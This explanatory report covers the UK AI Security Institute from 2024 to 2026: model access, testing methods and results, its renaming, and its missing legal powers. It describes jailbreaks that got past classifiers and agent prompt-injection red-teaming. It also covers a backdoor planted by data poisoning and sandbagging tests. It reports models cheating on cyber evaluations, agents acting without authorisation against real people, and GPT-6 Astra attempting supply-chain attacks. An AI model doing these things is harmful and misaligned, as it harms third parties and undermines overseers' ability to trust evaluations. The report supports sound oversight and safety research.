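Until 2026, the main doubt was whether companies would choose to share their models, but that year the US government began to decide who could use them. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June let the government spend up to 30 days before launch reviewing powerful new models for national security risks, under a voluntary framework. The administration said in August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose its contents.

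In June, the US also temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, essentially barring foreign users from them, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

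Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute. The model was designed for cybersecurity and life sciences, and only approved organisations could use it. Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but its statement did not confirm whether the institute had received the model.

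This was a serious gap for an institute that focuses on cyber-attacks and biological and chemical misuse. Its testers could not even open an account for Mythos 5.1 after the launch, as they could have with an ordinary public model.

Kelly and Jones both described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's account of spring 2024, when Anthropic had released models without a British test. Their claim may be true of the period since then, and if so, it is some of the best evidence that voluntary access had been working. Allowing a test was unusual enough in April 2024 that Google DeepMind made news by doing so, but by September 2026 testing was expected enough that Anthropic made news by not allowing it.

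OpenAI was still cooperating. Jones said the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release, but he did not say whether testing began before the release.

On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge gave a wider explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

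A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A reasonable argument for this is that a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which it could leak. But the argument doesn't explain why British and American testers could not work at the same time. The official's other reason was that "they're American companies", which has more to do with control than with security.

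The request only put the UK second in line, but that could leave it with no access before release. If a model is ready on 1 March, the US review takes the full 30 days and the company launches on 31 March, British testers get no access before release unless the company delays the launch for them. This may have happened with the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

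On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House would again let developers give the institute models before release, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented when Reuters asked (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph attributed the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and said it also covered Google DeepMind's models.

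The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. Butcher wrote that the White House's instruction had prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the Telegraph's story. If so, the instruction was in force by 1 September, when the model was released. The date the institute received its next unreleased model would be a better end point than the date of the Telegraph's report, since a company may have permission to share a model before it does so.

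### How secure is voluntary access?

Voluntary access has given the institute more than its critics might have expected in April 2024. Announced pre-release tests rose from one to several within the year, and by 2026 a missing test from Anthropic was unusual enough to make the news. The benefits to companies include free work by security-cleared specialists and some credibility with governments, which probably explains why access lasted so long without a law requiring it.

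The access is also easy to withdraw. In September 2026 the White House only had to ask, and Anthropic apparently complied. The UK had no contract to enforce and could only lobby. A British law requiring access might have given the UK more leverage over the companies, but it would also have exposed them to conflicting demands from two governments, and the US government has much more control over them.

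The institute could make its access easier to judge without publishing sensitive results. After each model's release, it could state whether it had tested the model beforehand, for how many days, and whether it had used a version without safeguards. It could also report how many requests for access developers had turned down.

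## What did the UK institute's tests and research find, and did developers act on them?

The UK institute's tests showed AI models improving very quickly at hacking, laboratory science and programming, and its experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixes they made because of the institute's findings, but neither has described delaying or cancelling a release. The institute's published figures mostly match the research behind them, but some are easy to misread. For example, the "62,000 vulnerabilities" in its 2025 review are successful attacks.

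### How the institute tests models

Many of the tests run automatically. To test a model's knowledge of biology, for example, the AI Security Institute asks it each question ten times, has other language models grade the answers, and compares the average score with the scores of human experts. Hacking tests are easier to grade, because the testers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, inside a computer system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds the flag. A longer version of this test uses a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to complete many steps of an attack in sequence.

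To test safeguards, the institute has an expert pose as an attacker and look for a universal jailbreak, and it records how much working time this takes.

In one of the institute's uplift studies, non-experts wrote plans for a difficult virology lab procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with the model, and the true figure is probably between 2.8 and 7.9. Odds compare successes with failures, so the same ratio can fit very different success rates. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, it would mean that 54% of the model group did, and if 50% succeeded, it would mean 82%. The institute gave only the ratio, so readers can't tell how many novices the model helped.

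### What the trends report found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together two years of such results. The main trends were as follows.

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 | Average success of the best model so far |
| Length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 | Experts estimated how long a person would need |
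| Biology questions | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above experts, 2025 | Over 280 open-ended questions |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | Clearly defined tasks, with estimated lengths |
| Time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Two models, released six months apart |

The biology percentages are relative to the experts' score, which was only 38% because the institute deliberately made the questions difficult. A model that does 60% better than the experts therefore scores about 61%.

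The institute may have understated the speed of progress. It plotted each model at its release date, but it tested later versions of some models from before 2025. If those versions were better, the early models look stronger than they were at release, and the improvement since then looks smaller. The testers also often could not retrain a model to bring out more of its abilities. However, in July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which would make scores too high wherever the testers missed it.

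Later results suggest that the institute's estimate of the hacking trend, at least, was too cautious. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, and two models then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Tasks get about 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. The institute had described eight months as an upper bound, so it was not wrong, but an official who planned around that number would have expected less than half the growth.

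The 40-fold jailbreak figure needs more caution, because it depends partly on whether somebody had happened to publish an attack that worked on the first model. The institute's experts broke that model in ten minutes with a public method, but they had to invent a new one for the second. The figure also concerns biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. In the same report, the AI Security Institute called improvements in safeguards "uneven" and wrote that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The UK government's press release acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable, but it also said "huge strides are being made".

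Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With this kind of automation, the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak may be a poor measure of security.

Beaumont wrote in his review that the trends report had put "hard numbers" behind the abilities of the most advanced systems for the first time. This is an exaggeration. The institute had already published results for five models in May 2024, and the trends report added a comparison over time.

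### What were the 62,000 vulnerabilities?

The institute's 2025 review contains a much larger number. Under the heading "We uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities", Beaumont wrote that a red-teaming exercise with "Grey Swan" had "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities across sectors". The company is Gray Swan AI, a security firm that runs public competitions in breaking AI systems. The number comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers from Gray Swan, the institute and several other organisations.

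The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The organisers built 44 simulated scenarios, each giving an AI agent some tools and a set of rules, and ran them on 22 models. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up patients' records but had to keep each patient's information from everyone else. An attacker won by getting it to reveal another patient's record. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

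Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and a little over 62,000 (3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. If ten people use the same trick to extract a record from the same model, that counts as ten successes, but the developer has only one weakness to fix.

The same competition can produce very different numbers, depending on what we count.

| What to count | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | about 1,800,000 |
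| Successful attacks | over 62,000 |
| Attacks selected for a reusable test | 4,700 |
| Pairs of one model and one scenario | 968 |
| Models | 22 |

The closest of these to a count of vulnerabilities is probably the 968 pairs (22 × 44) of a model and a rule it failed to keep. The organisers reported that every model failed in every scenario, so all 968 would count, with an average of 64 successful attacks on each. Even 968 may be too many, because a few underlying weaknesses seem to explain many of the failures. Attacks often worked on several models and in several scenarios, and one template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one of Google's models.

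The total of 62,000 probably also includes some mistakes. AI systems gave the first verdict on each attack, and experts from the institute reviewed appeals. Participants had reason to appeal only when their attacks were rejected, so uncorrected errors would tend to raise the total. The organisers used a stricter AI judge when they chose the 4,700 attacks for their reusable test.

The phrase "across sectors" could also mislead, because some of the scenarios were set in healthcare or finance but were simulations.

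The number of successes depends heavily on how many people take part and how long they keep trying, so doubling the prize money would probably have raised it without making any model less safe. The paper's other results are more informative. Most agents broke almost all of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attackers who hid instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while those who addressed the agent directly succeeded in 5.7%. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

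The institute played a limited part in the competition. It was a sponsor alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, coordinated the judging with the US institute, and contributed to the paper. Gray Swan supplied the platform, and the participants found the attacks. The exercise gave developers a good test for their agents, but much work remains between finding a successful attack and fixing the weakness behind it.

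### Two research papers

Beaumont listed a study of data poisoning under the same heading. Poisoning a model means slipping harmful documents into the text it learns from. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes and planted a backdoor so that a particular phrase would make a model produce gibberish. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not.

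This result means that an attack on a large model may be much more practical than researchers had thought. They had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. In the smallest model, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text. At that percentage, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents, but it still took 250, or only 0.00016% of the text.

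Souly and colleagues call it the largest study of its kind, and so did Beaumont. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models are thought to have, and producing gibberish is one of the less dangerous things a backdoor could make a model do. In smaller experiments, they also got models to answer harmful requests by poisoning a later stage of training. In another of these experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

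Four of the 13 authors, including the first, listed the institute as an affiliation. Six came from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and three from Anthropic. Beaumont credited Anthropic but not the Alan Turing Institute. Listing the study under vulnerabilities that the institute "helped fix" is also odd, because the researchers poisoned models that they had trained for the purpose and ended by calling for more research on defences.

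Beaumont described the other paper, on political persuasion, more accurately. He said it had over 76,000 participants, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported 76,977. The participants, UK adults, discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

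The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Five of the paper's ten authors listed the institute as an affiliation, including one of the two lead authors and one of the two senior authors. The paper was therefore joint work with universities, and the institute had a large share in it.

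The AI Security Institute's trends report appears to misstate one finding of this research. The institute wrote that persuasiveness rises with a model's size, both for open models that the researchers had trained in the same way and for models that companies had trained by their own methods. In their preprint of July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found this only for the first group, where a tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. For the companies' models, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a plausible range from −1.18 to +1.85, so there may have been no increase. Unless the analysis changed before the paper appeared in *Science* that December, the trends report overstated the finding for the models that most people use.

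### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The best evidence that developers acted on the institute's work comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. The institute's own *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published that week, mostly referred readers to those posts.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the UK institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May. The two teams spoke roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5.

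The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made some engineering changes, corrected how it enforced some policies, and retrained some of the programs that watch for harmful content. It also fixed gaps in its products' set-up that had let harmful material in or out without triggering those programs. VentureBeat reported that outside testers had found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and that their findings helped OpenAI's engineers make fixes before the launch. OpenAI's fastest repair, made within one business day, fixed a flaw the US institute had found.

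Anthropic made a larger change after giving the British and American institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous information. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers fooled them by, for example, falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a weakness Anthropic then patched. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic did not say which government's team found which flaw.

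Beaumont said the work with both companies found "dozens of vulnerabilities". This is plausible, since one report can describe several flaws, but neither company published a total that would confirm it.

These repairs are outcomes of the testing, but it is harder to judge how much difference they made. OpenAI also had over 5,000 hours of other testing, which might have found some of the same problems. The institute's testers also had advantages that criminals lack. For example, they could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring programs and use accounts that OpenAI would not ban. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without these advantages.

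The repairs may still be useful, because a patient attacker may eventually find what a well-informed tester finds in a week. Anthropic's restructuring is probably the strongest case for a real effect, because Anthropic had designed the defence itself and had a strong interest in making it work, yet this class of attack got through. But both companies had reasons to present the partnership well, and neither published measurements from before and after the repairs. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also relied on the companies for its account of what the testers had found.

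Neither post mentions a delayed release. OpenAI said it had deliberately not tied the testing to any one launch. This lets testers keep working after a deadline passes, but it also means no launch has to wait for them. In the government's factsheet, the AI Security Institute goes further and says its work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gives no example of a decision that changed.

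OpenAI's most cautious decisions seem not to have come from the UK institute's work. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it was applying its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, based on its own preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. At that level, a model can attack well-protected real systems by itself.

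### Who uses Inspect, and what the grants paid for

Developers are only one group that the institute hopes to influence. It also gives researchers software and money.

Beaumont described Inspect and its companion programs as the "most widely used government-backed evaluation tools" in the world. He wrote that governments, companies and academics used them, but named no users and gave no numbers. Limiting the claim to "government-backed" tools also makes it much easier to meet, because few governments have released anything similar. A comparison with tools built by companies and universities would be more informative.

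Users that have identified themselves include Apollo Research, which announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect, and METR, which decided to move to Inspect from software it had developed itself. Both specialise in testing frontier models and were early partners of the institute (METR under its old name, ARC Evals), so they are not typical users. But METR already had a working alternative, so its choice is better evidence of Inspect's quality than a long list of people who have tried it once.

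The institute has kept adding to the software. AISI says it released dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024, tools for running agents in isolation in August 2025, and ControlArena, for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI under control, in October 2025. Other groups can use these to repeat or adapt a test, which they can't do with the institute's confidential evaluations.

In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety, meaning how well society can cope with AI's risks. It had advertised grants of up to £200,000, so the total was probably no more than £4 million. The larger Alignment Project funds research on problems such as AI systems that act in unintended ways or escape human control. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects and a total fund of £27 million, some of which comes from other organisations. If the first 60 projects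 received the whole fund, they would have averaged £450,000 each.

Beaumont cited "thousands of proposals" as evidence that the grant programmes had succeeded. Those proposals show that researchers wanted the money. The institute had not yet announced the first alignment projects when he wrote, and even a year later it would be early to expect much from them. The programmes will have succeeded if the projects produce useful results that other funders would not have paid for.

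### From colour names to named models

The institute has become much more open about its tests of individual models. Its first published results, from tests in April 2024, covered five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know which models these were or whether the institute had access to the latest versions. The number of models is also uncertain, because in October 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it had reported results for four.

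In a May post whose results now look dated, AISI (2024) reported on five models without naming them. Several could solve simple hacking challenges meant for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Only two could complete short tasks as agents, such as simple software problems, and all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training, who could search the web and had up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix. Three models matched the experts, one fell slightly short, and the last gave many incomplete or partly wrong answers.

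Since then, the institute has named models in some publications but not others. It named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in tests with its US counterpart in late 2024, and three Claude models in a study of misaligned behaviour in November 2025. A month later it left all names out of the trends report, saying it wanted to show trends and not rank developers.

In 2026 the institute regularly published results for named models, especially on hacking, which let readers compare developers. That spring it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 separate hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder noted that the gap between the top two was within the margin of error.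 GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

These simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that they had no active defenders and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The networks also had weaknesses built in for the models to find.

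The institute designed a harder network, Zero Energy, to remove that last advantage. It spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so a model could get in only by finding a weakness the builders had not planted.

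Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in the title refers to a single run, which cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, which is still very cheap for a break-in of this kind. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

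The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than intended, and again nobody was defending the network. Even so, twelve successes out of twelve on a network that experts had tried to secure is strong evidence of ability.

The publication also gave outsiders a reason to believe OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models, which they had mostly had to take on trust. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. This practical effect was on the people who have to defend against such models, not on OpenAI, which built them.

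High scores for hacking may not embarrass a developer much, because they also show that its product is powerful, but the institute has published less flattering results too. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for "respecting task boundaries". On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on other people's software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

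The institute also disclosed a serious failure of its own in 2026. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an account of the incident and the security changes it was making, and in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

Naming developers would still help most in comparisons of safeguards. In the trends report, the institute wrote that basic jailbreaks worked on some developers' newest systems while others resisted for hours, but it did not identify either group. Naming a badly defended model could attract attackers. But if the jailbreaks are as widely available as the institute says, attackers can easily find out for themselves, and the model's customers are the people most likely not to know.

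## Did the UK institute's work change when "safety" became "security"?

Most of the UK institute's research continued after February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech. The institute even expanded its research on whether people can keep control of AI, which sounds more like safety than security. Its legal position changed much less than its leaders had hoped. In November 2024 they welcomed government plans to establish the institute in law, but two years later it still had no power to make a company share a model.

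### What ministers announced

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

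The press release said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle was blunter in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in a written statement to Parliament that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure the UK adopts AI responsibly.

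Official accounts differed on whether the institute's work had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the work "won't change", but the same document called the announcement a "reset". Hogarth, still the chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". But at the end of the year, Beaumont wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

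The government also used "security" more broadly than many people would. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described security as defence against things like cyber-attacks and crime, and safety as a slightly wider idea that also covers misinformation and AI's effects on society. By these definitions, a model that marks women down when sorting job applications is a safety problem but not a security problem. A model can also resist its operators' instructions without a criminal or hostile state being involved, but Kyle counted this kind of risk as part of the institute's work. He said in Munich that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

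### Was there anything to drop?

Critics thought the government was abandoning people AI might harm in less dramatic ways. One of them, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, welcomed quick action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He also wanted the government to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and pointed out that it had promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute.

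The institute's history only partly supports either side. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its "focus on bias, free speech and the risks of AI", but bias had never been a main focus. DSIT's plans of November 2023 included tests for biased outputs. Three months later Hogarth described a narrower programme, and Ilott and Leung's anniversary review did not mention bias. Kyle was therefore roughly right about the institute's recent priorities, but not about its original plans.

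The exclusion still mattered, because the institute could previously have returned to the subject without contradicting a minister. The alternatives Kyle named seem a poor substitute for an institute that can test frontier models before release. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the law on AI was "patchy and confused", that no single body coordinated AI regulation, and that the risks were particularly acute for minority groups. These findings support the critics' view that somebody needed to do the work. But many of the committee's examples, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action, concern how organisations use AI, so an institute that specialises in frontier models might not have been the right body to investigate them.

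Another objection was to the institute's new partners. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory turned the government's attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own vulnerabilities could be dangerous. The job Kyle described was to assess what models could do, not to put them into weapons. But working more closely with the security services probably does make the institute's results harder for outsiders to check. Kyle said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

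### What grew and what shrank

Ilott and Leung's review appeared three months before the name change, which makes it a good baseline. They listed five subjects for the institute's tests: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards, and impacts on society. The table compares this list and the earlier plans with what the institute did in 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | Before the change of name | Afterwards | What happened |
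|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tests of hacking ability | Harder simulated networks and regular results for named models | Grew |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Question sets and work with experts | More demanding tests and uplift studies | Continued |
| Safeguards | Basic jailbreaks | Months of joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic | Grew |
| Human control of AI | Tests of autonomous agents | Tests for self-replication and hidden abilities, and a large research fund | Grew, partly under the name "alignment" |
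| Impacts on society | Study of how AI affects its users | Persuasion, emotional reliance and economic effects | Continued, often under more specific names |
| Crime | Not a separate subject | A team working with the Home Office | New, but missing from the 2025 review |
| Bias | In the 2023 plans, but not in the 2024 review | Excluded by ministers | Formally dropped |

Persuasion is an obvious test case because it concerns society more than security in the everyday sense. Ilott and Leung had named the manipulation of whole populations as a risk worth measuring, and the institute later published its large study of political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. The study found that more persuasive models were also less accurate, which is closely related to disinformation, a subject in the 2023 plans. A minister could justify this research as protection against foreign interference in elections.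 But a study with tens of thousands of participants takes a long time to prepare, so its publication may reflect the institute's priorities before the change more than those after it.

The work on emotional reliance is more recent. In late 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind. According to Beaumont, its subjects include AI's impact on economic activity and "socio-affective alignment", which roughly means whether an AI system serves people well when they form an emotional relationship with it. Job losses and emotional reliance on chatbots are not obvious national security problems. The critic quoted by UKAuthority, who worried that the government would neglect AI's effects on jobs, may therefore have been too pessimistic on that point. But Beaumont was describing plans, which don't show how many people will work on each subject.

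The clearest growth was in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that powerful models "might resist human control". During 2025 the institute expanded its alignment tests, built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tested ways to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. The first projects from its alignment research fund followed in February 2026.

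Ministers presented this work as part of the security remit. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing about the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, said the institute focused on emerging risks "with serious security implications". In March he told another MP that the institute was researching loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament. The new name does not seem to have held this research back, and may have made it easier to defend to people suspicious of the word "safety".

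The criminal misuse team was the most concrete addition in Kyle's announcement, but there is less public record of its work. Beaumont's review does not mention the team, fraud or child sexual abuse in any of the ten achievements it lists. The work may be confidential, or the team may have been too new to have results.

These comparisons rely on what the institute chose to publish. Staff numbers or spending by subject would show much more clearly which work had grown, but the institute does not seem to have published either.

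### The missing law

Ilott and Leung had also hoped that a statutory footing would make it clearer to developers how to work with the institute. Others expected the institute to gain that footing soon. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, described the tests as coming "ahead of statutory powers" in the headline of *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*.

According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the law was supposed to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the UK's AI safety institute into an arm's-length body, which would put some distance between its staff and ministers.

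Even that law might not have guaranteed access, because the 2024 Seoul commitments don't require companies to let governments test their models. The institute would have needed a separate power to demand access.

By 2026, ministers were describing a different approach. In April, Narayan said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" and that the institute's role was to gather evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. Under this approach, a medical device regulator would oversee AI that reads hospital scans, for example. In May, he told MPs that the government was building expertise through the institute, developing an industry that checks AI products, and ensuring strong regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. His list did not include a law on frontier AI.

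In September, Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about this in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan that month to ask about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he was "happy to confirm" that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not mention a bill.

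Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own findings, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute's expertise but identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. These included the lack of statutory powers for model access, of any power to stop a model's release, and of any duty to report incidents. The MPs also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

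The committee acknowledged that any British law would be limited because US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's legal reach. Parliament could still make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK. That might work well for a product with many British customers, but a company could instead launch later in the UK, or not at all.

The government does not seem to have introduced the planned bill, and the institute may now be closer to ministers than it was. The government's web page for the institute describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, although the institute's own website still places it in DSIT. Being near the Prime Minister probably helps the institute get attention, but it takes the institute further from being an arm's-length body.

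### New leaders

The institute's leadership also changed at least twice in two years. Ilott was director in November 2024, and Beaumont had replaced him by late 2025. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was in charge, and by November he shared the title of director with Nate Burnikell. De Zoete was also chief executive, a post that DSIT had promised in 2023 to fill "shortly".

Jade Leung joined the institute in 2023 and became its chief technology officer. She was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute's technical leadership direct access to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's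 AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The promotion in the headline therefore also meant losing a full-time technical leader. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course", but the announcement did not name a new chief technology officer.

MPs were also struggling to arrange a meeting with the new leadership. On 7 September Byrne wrote to de Zoete, asking him to find a date "at the earliest possible opportunity" and to reply within about a week.

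### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript that includes both passages he read in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

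The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explained the danger. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If better AI does more of the research that produces AI, each generation could speed up the next. If AI did all the work, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could measure them or develop protections. The institute also wrote that there were reasons progress might slow down.

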